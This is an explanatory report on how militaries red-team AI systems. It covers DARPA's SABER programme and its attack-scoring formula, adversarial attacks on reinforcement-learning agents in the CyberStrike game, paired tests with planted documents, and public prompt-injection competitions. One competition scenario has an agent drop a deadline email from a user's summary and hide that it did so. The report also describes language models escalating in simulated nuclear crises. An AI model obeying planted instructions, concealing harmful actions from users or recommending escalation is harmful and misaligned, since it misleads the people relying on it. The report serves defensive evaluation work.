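The red team can use four kinds of methods. Physical methods change what is in front of the sensors, using printed patterns, decoys or camouflage. Adversarial-AI methods find inputs or training examples that will make a model fail. Cyber methods break into the computers that hold the data or run the model, and electronic warfare uses directed energy to corrupt what the sensors receive.

The team can combine these methods in sequence. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation for contractors, allows a cyber intrusion that copies a model to improve a later attack. It also allows the team to change the sensor data so that the AI steers wrongly, but not to take over the steering directly, because that bypasses the AI. Field tests could miss another of the solicitation's examples, in which an attacker poisons the training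 data so that the model performs well on test ranges but badly in one particular environment.

Contractors develop attacks and combine them into a toolkit, and other teams provide vehicles they have already built. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centres, designs the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates them. According to DARPA, the programme's score mainly measures the government team, so that team will be evaluating itself. Outside evaluators would make the results easier to trust.

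SABER covers discriminative AI, meaning models that interpret data, such as object detectors, and excludes language models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms this but says that experience of attacking language models might be useful. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red teaming generative AI but neglecting older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. That is a sensible reason for the choice, but it means SABER won't test prompt injection or the language models in Maven.

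Making the vehicles more robust is also outside SABER's scope. The red team will give feedback to the vehicle teams, but the programme follows the procedure above only as far as scoring and leaves repairs to others.

### The ground-vehicle and drone exercises

SABER has two exercises, which differ in ways that affect an attacker.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
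| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Optical and perhaps thermal |
| Movement | Along predictable paths | In three dimensions, from any direction |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Lower the mission success rate |
| Planned location | Near Seattle | West Point, New York |

The ground vehicle's perception software turns sensor data into a map of its surroundings, the planning software chooses a path, and low-level controls drive the vehicle. The red team attacks perception directly and expects the errors to spread to planning and control. The team can guess where the vehicle will pass, but it has to deal with several types of sensor at once. The drone has fewer sensors, but a pattern on the ground has to work from every direction and from a distance, which the patches in RAND's experiment could not do.

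DARPA has not publicly confirmed which ground vehicle it will use. One prospective bidder assumed it would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, and DARPA answered the bidder's question without confirming or correcting the assumption. The assumption is plausible because DARPA (2026) describes RACER's software as suitable for any ground vehicle.

Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1 the red team uses only existing tools, to establish a baseline. It then brings in the contractors' new tools, and its score should rise to 10, 20 and finally 40 percent above the baseline. The long cycle leaves time for slow attacks. The exercises include a working system for retraining the models, and the red team will try to poison the retraining data, although DARPA doesn't guarantee that the vehicle teams will train on the poisoned data.

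DARPA plans to test at all four access levels, from white-box to hidden-box. This seems to conflict somewhat with the solicitation, which rules out giving the red team passwords, ready-made backdoors or a copy of the model before an attack. A team could still get white-box access by stealing the model. But the later FAQ promises "different amounts" of information, so the organisers probably intend to share some of it.

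Testing four access levels in one short experiment leaves few runs for each. Each experiment lasts at least seven days. If a vehicle managed six runs a day, seven days would give 21 pairs of runs, or about five for each access level. If the attack had no effect, five pairs with differing results would all go against the attacked vehicle one time in 32, so that outcome would be fairly good evidence of an effect. Four out of five would not be, because a result at least that bad would come up by chance about 19 percent of the time. The small number of pairs will be a bigger problem for the drone exercise, which records only success or failure, than for the ground exercise, which measures average speed and so gets more information from each run.

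### Contracts, timing and results

DARPA dated its first known SABER contracts 1 February 2026. BAE Systems received $3,888,370, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice. BidPulsar, which republishes such notices, lists $4,699,075 for Lockheed Martin. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. There may be others, since Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that DARPA might award more. That headline is misleading, because DARPA is paying for attacks and assessment.

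DARPA had planned to begin in November 2025. If the programme's 24 months began with the February contracts instead, the exercises would fall as follows.

| Experiment | Target for the score | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Baseline | June 2026 | March 2027 |
| Month 3 | 10% above baseline | August 2026 | May 2027 |
| Month 6 | 20% above baseline | November 2026 | August 2027 |
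| Month 9 | 40% above baseline | February 2027 | November 2027 |

On this schedule, two ground experiments should have taken place by early October 2026. No public results, or even confirmation that the experiments happened, had appeared by then. This silence isn't very informative, because SABER is a Secret programme, participants need DARPA's approval to publish, and the most useful results would also help an enemy.

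### How SABER scores an attack

SABER gives each attack a score $R$ for red-team effectiveness:

$$R = \frac{1}{w_P P + w_T T + w_C C}.$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The weights $w_P$, $w_T$ and $w_C$ add to 1 and reflect how much each part matters in the exercise. A high score means the attack does a lot of damage quickly and cheaply.

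Suppose an attack cuts the ammunition vehicle's speed from 10 to 4 metres a second, so that $P = 0.4$. With $T = 0.5$, $C = 0.2$ and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25,

$$R = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{0.375} \approx 2.67.$$

If the speed falls to 2 metres a second at the same time and cost, $R$ is about 3.64.

These numbers look better than they are, because a red team that did nothing would score 2. The vehicle would drive normally, so $P$ would be 1, while $T$ and $C$ would be 0. An attack beats inaction only if

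$$w_P(1-P) > w_T T + w_C C.$$

With the time and cost in the example, an attack has to reduce the speed to less than 6.5 metres a second. An attack that reduced it to 7 would score only 1.90.

A score can also rise without more damage. To improve on 2.67 by 40 percent, the red team could bring the speed down from 4 to about 1.9 metres a second, or leave the speed at 4 and cut both the time and the cost by about 61 percent. A cheaper attack is dangerous because an enemy can use it more often, but a commander would want to know which change had raised the score. DARPA intends the formula to reveal trade-offs, so it would make sense to publish $P$, $T$ and $C$ beside $R$. Scores from the two exercises still won't be directly comparable, because DARPA may change the weights and will set the scales for time and cost separately for each.

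In the drone exercise, one line in Bastian's slides would reverse the score. The slides define $P$ as $N/B$, with $N$ listed as "mission failure rate" and $B$ as "mission success rate". Suppose drones normally succeed in 80 percent of missions, and a weak attack cuts this to 40 percent and a strong one to 20 percent. With the failure rate as the numerator, $P$ would be 60/80, or 0.75, for the weak attack and 80/80, or 1, for the strong one. With the same weights, time and cost as before, the red team would score 1.82 for the weak attack and only 1.48 for the strong one.

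In the solicitation, DARPA defines $P$ as performance under attack divided by normal performance, requires it to lie between zero and one, and sets the red team the goal of reducing the drones' success rate. The numerator and denominator should therefore both be success rates. This makes $P$ 0.5 for the weak attack and 0.25 for the strong one, giving scores of 2.35 and 3.33. The same slide defines $N$ in words as the system's performance under attack, so the failure rate in its table seems to be a slip or a loose description of the red team's goal.

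### Safe and silent failures with the same score

In a hypothetical test, two ammunition vehicles under attack each take 25 minutes to cover the 6 kilometres, an average of 4 metres a second. One detects that its camera and lidar disagree, stops for 15 minutes, warns the crew and finishes the trip at normal speed once they have checked the track. The other drives slowly around obstacles that don't exist, leaves the cleared track twice and raises no alert. Both attacks score 2.67 if they take the same time and money.

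Some worse failures get an even lower damage score. An attack that hides a soldier from the vehicle's sensors may not slow it down, so $P$ can stay at 1 even if the vehicle hits him. But if the cautious vehicle stops and stays stopped, $P$ falls to 0 and the red team gets the highest possible damage score. A developer who wanted to keep the red team's score down would therefore have a reason to remove the safe stop.

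DARPA designed SABER's score to compare attacks, not to certify vehicles. Delay is also a real harm when a unit is waiting for ammunition, and an enemy may only want to stop the vehicle. DARPA also intends to vary how stealthy the attacks are and to account for a human supervisor's decisions, but the published formula has no term for either. If $R$ is the only figure a commander receives, they can't tell the cautious vehicle from the silent one.

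### Measures that would fill the gap

A few extra measurements, suggested here and not part of DARPA's published design, would distinguish the two vehicles. The most important is $S$, the share of attacked runs that end in a silent failure. An alert should count only if it comes early enough for the crew to act.

A vehicle could reduce $S$ to zero by raising an alert on every trip, so testers have to report the false alarm rate from the clean runs alongside $S$. They should also report how long before the harm the alert came and how quickly the vehicle recovered after the attack. Twenty attacked and twenty clean runs with each vehicle might give the following figures.

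| | Cautious vehicle | Silent vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Score $R$ | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Silent failures, attacked runs | 1 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| False alarms, clean runs | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Typical warning before harm | 15 minutes | None |
| Recovery after the attack ends | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |

Most units would probably prefer the cautious vehicle, though three false alarms in twenty trips would be a nuisance. These figures should stay separate from $R$, because adding them to it would hide that choice again. Collisions and departures from the track also each need their own count.

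None of this should take much extra work, because the red team has to log its attacks anyway and the vehicles presumably record their own alerts. Reporting $S$ at each access level would also show whether an enemy needs inside knowledge to cause harm without setting off an alert.

A retest would take more effort, because the vehicle teams would have to fix the weaknesses found in month 9 and then face both the old attacks and new ones. SABER's schedule has no obvious place for a retest, since the drone exercise begins the month after the ground exercise ends and is followed by only two months of winding down.

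## Testing a system that recommends decisions

Testers can time an ammunition vehicle over 6 kilometres, but they have no comparable way to measure how good a recommendation is. If the targeting tool advises a commander to strike a bridge now instead of waiting a day for better imagery, and the strike succeeds, the advice may still have been poor. Testers can't tell, because nobody will know what would have happened if the commander had waited.

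*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells the story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and heard that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. A tester who checked only whether the prediction came true would have passed the oracle. Probasco and colleagues also point out that more data can't remove some kinds of uncertainty. A thousand flips of a fair coin establish the chance of heads quite precisely but don't help predict the next flip, and an enemy's next move may be similar. Simulations can only partly substitute for the missing answers, because researchers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models apart from those based on physics.

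Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same model can recommend a strike in one run and a delay in the next, given identical inputs. If the recommendation changes after an adversarial attack, the attack may not be the cause.

When testers don't know the right answer, they can still check whether the advice changes when it shouldn't. Reordering the reports in a case file, or altering a detail about a launcher that the army has already destroyed, should not affect which target the system recommends next. However, this check doesn't measure the quality of the advice, so a tool that always recommended the same bad option would pass.

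### Attacks on agents in CyberStrike

Advice is easier to score in a game because a game has a definite result. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) built a game called CyberStrike at the research organisation MITRE, described in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*. They used reinforcement learning agents rather than language models. Such an agent plays a game many times and adjusts itself towards the actions that earned rewards.

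In CyberStrike, the blue agent controls four hackers and tries to break into one target in a red network of eight computers. Some of these computers defend others. If a hacker attacks a computer whose defender is still running, the blue agent can lose that hacker for the rest of the game. One of the four can eavesdrop safely to learn which computers defend which, so the best strategy is to eavesdrop first and then work inwards from the undefended computers.

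The agent receives the state of the game as a list of 100 numbers, 64 of which describe the defensive links between red computers. Each attack altered one number at one moment. This changed what the agent observed but not the game itself, so it could affect the result only by making the agent act differently. When it did, the researchers played out the rest of the game and compared the ending with the unattacked game's. One of their main measures was the number of red computers still running at the end.

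The researchers recorded 10,000 moments from an agent's games. With 100 numbers to try at each moment, there were a million possible attacks. Playing out the rest of the game for every successful one would take too long, so they used a sample.

They then ranked the agent's inputs by the average damage from attacks on each number. For one agent, eight of the ten most damaging inputs concerned defensive links. The most damaging recorded whether computer 3 defended computer 2. An agent that can't see this link may send a hacker against computer 2 too early. When averaged by time step, attacks on that number did the most damage at steps 10 and 15. In the first two steps, they tended to backfire, leaving fewer red computers running than in the unattacked games.

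Using the same method, the developers of a targeting tool might find that its advice depends heavily on one field, such as whether a launcher can move, and mainly in the last hour before a decision. They could then require a second source for that field. Timing also matters for red teams, because a team that attacked CyberStrike only in the opening moves would have concluded that this input was safe.

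Bissey and colleagues also tested whether attacks calculated on one agent worked on another, using three agents trained with A2C and two with DQN. The result depended mainly on which agent was attacked, not on which agent the attack was calculated on. For the two DQN agents, attacks calculated on the target itself forced the attacker's chosen action 45.8 percent of the time on one and 2.3 percent on the other. Attacks calculated on other agents never forced it on either. Against the A2C agents, both kinds of attack rarely forced the chosen action, and succeeded about equally often. Keeping the agents secret would therefore have protected the first DQN agent well against this kind of attack, but the A2C agents hardly at all.

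The experiment differs from a military decision in several ways. The attacker could write directly to the agent's inputs, which on a classified system would normally require a break-in. There was only one attack per game, no human reviewed the agent's choice, and the agent had no way to raise an alert. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), an earlier study, used two simulated battles and ran 100 games at each attack strength. It found that each increase in strength did less additional damage. The security evaluation curve therefore falls fastest under weak attacks, which are also the hardest for people to notice.

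### A paired test with one planted document

Testers can run a *paired test* on a language model that gives advice. They prepare a case file of intercepts, images and posts, and a question with a few possible answers. They make two versions of the file. One contains a planted document, and the other has a harmless document of the same type and length in its place, because any extra text can change the answer. The model processes each version many times, in random order and with no memory of earlier runs. The testers record the recommendation and any manipulation alert from every run.

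Suppose the tool recommends option A in 45 of 50 clean runs but only 30 of 50 planted runs. The difference is 30 percentage points. Its *standard error*, which is roughly how far the measured difference would typically be from the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.08,$$

or 8 points. The true difference probably lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so between about 14 and 46 points. The planted document almost certainly changed the advice, although the size of the change is still quite uncertain.

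Suppose the tool also raises an alert in 2 clean and 12 planted runs. Alerts are more frequent when the document is planted, but 38 of the 50 planted runs have none. The 100 runs might break down as follows.

| | Clean runs | Planted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Option A, no alert | 43 | 26 |
| Option A, alert | 2 | 4 |
| Another option, alert | 0 | 8 |
| Another option, no alert | 5 | 12 |

The tool chose another option without an alert in 5 clean runs, so about 5 of the 12 runs in the bottom right corner would probably have gone that way without an attack. It would therefore be wrong to call all 12 silent failures, but testers can't tell which ones to exclude. When a tool's choices vary between runs, testers can estimate how often an attack does harm but can't always tell whether it harmed a particular run.

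The increase from 5 to 12 is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. The attack may therefore have caused either a serious number of silent failures or almost none. Halving the standard error requires four times as many runs, or 200 of each version.

Five runs of each version would settle very little. A likely result is that the tool recommends A in all five clean runs and three of the five planted ones. If the document had no effect, and two of the ten runs happened to go against A, both would fall among the planted runs with probability

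$$\frac{5 \times 4}{10 \times 9} \approx 0.22.$$

Chance is therefore a plausible explanation. The small test can also miss a real effect. If the tool's true rate of recommending A is 90 percent in clean runs and 60 percent in planted runs, it will still recommend A at least as often in the planted runs in about 21 percent of such tests. If the tool recommends A in all five clean runs, it would have to recommend against A in at least four of the five planted runs before chance became an unlikely explanation.

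Repeating one case file, however many times, shows only how the tool handles that file and that document. To learn how it handles missile units in general, testers need different files. Twenty files with ten runs of each version would usually be more useful than one file with two hundred runs of each version.

How much the advice should change depends on what the document contains. If it contains a prompt injection, text that the model follows as an instruction, the advice shouldn't move in the direction of that instruction. A believable false report is harder to judge because a competent analyst would also give it some weight. Testers could add a third version of the file with a note identifying the report as false. If the tool's advice still moves away from A, the tool can't disregard information labelled as false.

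### Inconsistent and escalatory advice without an attack

Language models can give inconsistent or alarming advice even when no enemy is manipulating them. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) asked five models for advice in their own words. Their answers varied in meaning by much more than a change of wording could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. These models are all old, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

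The models were more consistent when asked about a specific incident than about the crisis in general, probably because the specific question had fewer sensible answers. A narrow question should therefore need fewer runs. If the tool answers in free text, testers have to decide beforehand which answers count as option A, and whoever sorts the answers shouldn't know which version of the file produced them.

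In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied escalation by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never accommodated the opponent or withdrew.

Testers should count nuclear threats, battlefield nuclear use and nuclear attacks on an enemy's cities separately, because they are very different outcomes. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios. This figure is easy to misread because it counts threats, and the underlying paper describes strategic nuclear attack as rare. Live Science's *AI war games almost always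 escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* has a more dramatic headline, but the article notes that the study has not been peer reviewed.

The models also played leaders rather than advisers, and might behave differently when asked to set out options for a human. Payne acknowledges in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving chatbots control of missiles, but says they already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often a particular tool will recommend escalation, but it does give a reason to measure this.

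A high baseline can hide manipulation. Suppose a tool recommends escalation in 95 percent of clean runs and the enemy wants escalation, perhaps to provoke a serious mistake. Even an attack that worked every time could add only 5 percentage points. In a test with 50 runs of each version, that might mean 50 recommendations to escalate instead of 47 or 48, a difference that could easily be chance. With a baseline of 50 percent, the same attack could add 50 points. Testers should therefore choose case files that leave room for the advice to move in the direction the enemy wants. They should also report the 95 percent rate itself as a problem, because an enemy who wants this tool to recommend escalation may only need to start a crisis.

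Manipulation in the other direction would be easier to detect. If the tool recommends withdrawal in none of 50 clean runs but in 5 of 50 planted runs, the probability that all five would fall among the planted runs by chance is only about 3 percent.

A fixed set of scenarios makes it easier to measure the baseline again when the model changes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, proliferation, non-proliferation and arms control, and might be a starting point for testing strategic decisions. A targeting tool would need scenarios closer to the decisions it supports.

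### Prompt injection in public competitions

The largest measurements of prompt injection come from two competitions run by the security company Gray Swan AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one. In both, members of the public tried to win prize money by making AI agents misbehave in simulated tasks.

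| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate for planted text | 27.1% of sessions on average | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

The two competitions calculated their rates differently, used different models and tasks, and defined success differently, so the last row doesn't show that models became safer.

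In the first competition, participants could either type to the agent directly or plant text in material it would read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions, compared with 27.1 percent for planted text. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 percent. This is a problem for decision support, because an enemy normally can't type into a classified tool but can plant text in the material it reads. The organisers also tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models. A single attempt made the models break the rules in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, and within 10 to 100 attempts most models had broken them in nearly every scenario.

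The later competition is closer to a test for silent failure because it generally required the attack to stay hidden. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The equivalent for the targeting tool would be a planted post that makes it drop a report of a launcher and produce an otherwise normal list.

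The two requirements were partly independent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant model, about 16 percent of attempts produced the harmful action, and about 53 percent of those also met the requirements for the final answer, such as hiding what had happened, which gives the overall rate of 8.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, rarely carried out the harmful action, and when it did, its answer met the second requirement only about 24 percent of the time. In most of the other cases, an attentive user might presumably have noticed something suspicious in the answer, although a clue in the text is a much weaker warning than an alert. The system's log would also show the action, but Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complicated for people to check well.

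Average rates hide large differences between tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or roughly 325 in each if participants spread their efforts evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance that a scenario survived would be

$$0.995^{325} \approx 0.20,$$

so about 7 of the 37 should have survived. In fact 24 did, while participants broke the other 13. Uneven effort could explain part of this, but some tasks were probably much easier to attack than others. A commander would want to know whether dropping a launcher from a list was one of them.

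The researchers later reran 2,679 successful attacks, and many failed on the same model they had worked on before. Results were relatively repeatable on some models, including the Claude and GPT families, where about half or more of the reruns succeeded. A red team can therefore show a commander that an attack is possible with one success, but it needs a paired test to show how often the attack works.

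Attacks that had beaten strong models often worked on other models too. The 44 attacks in the rerun set that had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. An enemy can therefore practise on the most resistant model on public sale, even if the military uses a different one, and red teams should do the same.

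These results probably overstate how often a real attack would succeed. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas an enemy would have to guess much of this. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, and in one comparison a model resisted attacks slightly better with it on. In other respects, the tests were less demanding than a real attack. Each attacker controlled only part of one source and had a single turn, while an enemy could plant material in several sources over weeks.

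Several companies whose models were tested also sponsored the competition, and their employees helped write the paper. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which removes one possible source of bias. The models date from 2025, but Chen and colleagues also succeeded in attacking newer ones, such as Claude Sonnet 5, after repeated attempts.

In nearly all of the later competition's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken a specific harmful action, such as marking an email as read. Moving a target from third place to first in a tool's rankings is less obvious, and an enemy might achieve it with a false report that contains no instruction. The competition's low success rates therefore don't show that such rankings are hard to manipulate.

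### The Pentagon's search for an evaluation harness

Running hundreds of paired tests by hand would be impractical, especially if the military keeps changing models. An *evaluation harness* is software that feeds test cases to an AI system, records the outputs and scores them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) reports that two US government offices asked companies for one on 11 March: the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. They called the project MYSTIC DEPOT and gave companies until 24 March to respond.

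The agencies wanted a harness that could test any supplier's AI against the government's own criteria, on unclassified networks, classified clouds and computers cut off from outside networks. It had to take in new models automatically, produce repeatable assessments, simulate poor communications and run automated red teaming with "adversarial prompts and attack patterns". The companies were also to develop benchmarks and a way to stop suppliers from gaming them.

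The most useful requirement for decision support may be to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, quotes the announcement as saying the evaluation must show whether the combined team does better than either alone. A tool that performs well alone could still make its users worse at their jobs, for instance if they accepted its bad advice too readily.

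A harness of this kind could run the paired tests described above on every new model within hours of its arrival. Its automated attacks would need to adapt to the system's defences, because several defences against prompt injection looked almost perfect when tested with a fixed collection of hostile prompts, until someone designed an attack for them. Neither DefenseScoop nor Peck mentions a requirement to score manipulation alerts or count silent failures, but the harness could record both if its buyers asked for them.

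It isn't clear what became of the project. The Defense Innovation Unit says it often awards contracts within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant late May to late June 2026 if counted from the deadline. No award seems to have become public by early October. The agencies may have chosen a supplier without announcing it, since part of the work is classified. They may also still be deciding, or have dropped the idea.

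## How testing a machine differs from testing a human operator

A paired test can show that a planted document changes a tool's advice, but an enemy can also deceive the analyst who reads that advice. Organisations tested people for vulnerability to deception long before they had AI, using quite different methods.

### Methods for testing people

In *simulated phishing*, an organisation sends its own staff a deceptive email, perhaps about a change to the holiday policy, and counts who clicks the link. This is a form of social engineering, which Majumdar and colleagues describe as the part of security testing that targets people through phishing and impersonation. Simulated phishing is cheap and easy to score, but deciding whether to click a link is much simpler than judging whether an intelligence report is genuine.

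In an *opposing-force exercise*, a military unit trains against soldiers who play the enemy and try to mislead it with decoys, false radio traffic or feints. Afterwards, umpires can compare where the commander thought the enemy was with where it really was. The setting is realistic, but nobody can rerun an exercise under the same conditions without the feint. If a commander misjudges the enemy's position after a feint, it is therefore hard to tell whether the feint or poor scouting caused the mistake.

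In security vetting, investigators check records and interview the person and their acquaintances, looking for reasons why the person might knowingly help an enemy, such as large debts or undisclosed foreign contacts. Vetting reveals little about whether an honest analyst would believe a false report. The closest equivalent for a machine is to investigate its supplier and training data.

*Simulator studies* put operators at a mock-up of their workstation and run a scripted situation. Researchers can show every participant the same false radar track and time each response. This is the closest human equivalent to a paired test on a language model, except that someone who has seen the false track once can't be surprised by it again.

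### A phishing trial with 19,789 employees

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports on one of the largest tests of this kind. Between January and October 2023, the medical centre UC San Diego Health sent each employee one simulated phishing email in each of eight monthly rounds, using ten different lures in total.

The medical centre randomly divided employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four of them, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or specific to that email. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Within each group, employees received the lures in different orders, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from that of an easier email.

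The lure mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a link about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8 percent for one about the vacation policy. On average, the trained groups failed just 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. One likely reason is that more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19 percent less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

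In the first month 9.7 percent of employees clicked, and by the end of the study 56 percent had clicked at least once. The study's figures imply that people clicked on about 13 percent of the emails. If these clicks had been spread randomly among employees, about 65 percent would have clicked at least once. The actual 56 percent is not far below that, so clicking was not confined to a careless minority.

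Rozema and Davis (2025) titled their large study *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. Such results are hard to interpret without a randomised control group. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) point out that training usually follows a click, so the people who receive it have already shown they are susceptible. They also found that employees who engaged with the training page were more persistent in their behaviour than those who dismissed it. This may be because a test without consequences makes people bolder.

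### The argument that machines need a different test

The case for testing machines differently rests on five premises:

1. Testers can reset a machine and rerun it thousands of times.
2. They can search its internals for weaknesses.
3. Copies of a machine share the same flaws, and an enemy can rehearse on a stolen or similar copy.
4. A person remembers past tricks, grows suspicious and asks colleagues.
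5. Consent, fatigue and cost limit tests on people.

The conclusion is that testers can search for a machine's worst-case behaviour but can mostly only sample people's typical behaviour. All five premises are partly true, but their exceptions affect test design.

**Reruns** matter most for rare failures. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 runs have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it:

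$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95.$$

Eight emails to one employee would have less than a 1 percent chance of revealing a weakness that rare.

Language models are partly random, so two runs can differ even after a reset, which is a reason to do more runs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends randomised testing partly for this reason. Updates are a bigger problem, so testers need a frozen copy of the whole tool, including its document store and any data saved from earlier sessions. Even with a frozen copy, testers may manage only a few runs a day in a field test of a vehicle.

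A white-box red team, which has access to a model's internals, can calculate which small changes to a picture will do the most damage. Nobody can do this with a human analyst's brain. Access doesn't make the model easy to understand, but the team can find an input that causes a failure without knowing why it does. Many suppliers don't give testers this access. Testers can still search many closed systems for failures by trial and error, although this black-box search may miss weaknesses that a white-box team would find.

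**Shared flaws** make an attack on a machine reusable. Apart from random variation, an attack that works on one copy should work on every copy with the same set-up. People vary more, and even the vacation email failed with 69 percent of its recipients. Whether this variety helps the defender depends on how many people the enemy has to fool. Suppose ten operators each have a 30.8 percent chance of falling for a trick, independently of one another. The chance that at least one falls for it is

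$$1 - 0.692^{10} \approx 0.97,$$

while the chance that all ten do is less than 1 in 100,000. For ten identical machines that always respond in the same way, both chances would be 30.8 percent. Variety among people is thus a weakness when an enemy needs only one victim, as in phishing, but it is a strength when several people have to approve a target.

That calculation is too favourable to people, because colleagues don't make mistakes independently. Majumdar and colleagues recount that before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts reportedly all agreed that Arab troop movements were not a threat. Israeli intelligence later created a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, "the opposite side", to challenge prevailing assumptions. An enemy who knows a unit's doctrine can probably guess some of its blind spots, even without copies of its members to practise on. Testers should therefore find out whether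 the people who check each other's work had the same training and saw the same briefing.

People can spoil a test by remembering a trick or warning others about it. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long phishing simulation that tried to prevent this. Nobody received the same template twice or more than ten tests in total, and the emails went out at random times during the month. The simulation covered more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies, according to Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025).

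It is less clear that memory protects people from a real enemy. The small effect of training at UC San Diego Health suggests that employees who had learned about one trick often still fell for another. Asking colleagues may also become harder as AI replaces staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven and twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq War. Developers can also give a tool a memory, such as a list of accounts that have posted false reports, but an enemy could then try to corrupt the list.

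Organisations can deceive their staff in a test, although consent, fatigue and cost limit such tests. UC San Diego Health's employees knew that phishing simulations took place but not when, and their employer assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. An army could do the same with a false report about lorries, but a false warning of an incoming missile could cause panic or a real launch.

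The number of people needed may be a greater obstacle. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,700 people per group for a 90 percent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. Few armed forces have that many analysts using the same tool. Testing machines also costs money, but testers can run one frozen copy of a language model 2,700 times without fatigue or growing suspicion affecting the results.

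### Worst cases and typical cases

The conclusion still holds, but the difference is one of degree. UC San Diego Health did a small search of its own by trying ten lures, and the most effective one fooled 17 times as large a share of recipients as the least effective. A determined enemy would keep looking for a better lure. An automated attacker can search much faster against a machine, making hundreds of attempts at a single scenario.

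Some comparisons between people and machines are misleading because the two are tested differently. Suppose a red team breaks a model in 90 percent of scenarios after hundreds of attempts at each, while staff click on 13 percent of phishing emails. These figures don't show that people are harder to manipulate, because the first comes from a search for weaknesses and the second from a sample of typical behaviour. A fair comparison would test both on the same fixed set of false inputs, with one attempt at each. Testers can then search for the machine's worst case and report it separately.

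People and models are both difficult to fix. Programmers can often fix ordinary software with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues write that many well-known flaws in AI have no known fix. The phishing results suggest that common corporate training doesn't fix people either. The usual response is to add another layer of defence, and in decision support the human is supposed to be that layer.

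### When people should catch a machine's errors

In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argues that a human overseer can catch many attacks because the tricks that fool AI rarely fool people. For example, altering a few pixels would not make a person mistake a turtle for a rifle. Danks makes an exception for intelligence and surveillance systems that process more data than people can look at. If software on a sensor passes on only the unusual pictures, it may discard the evidence of an attack before an analyst sees it.

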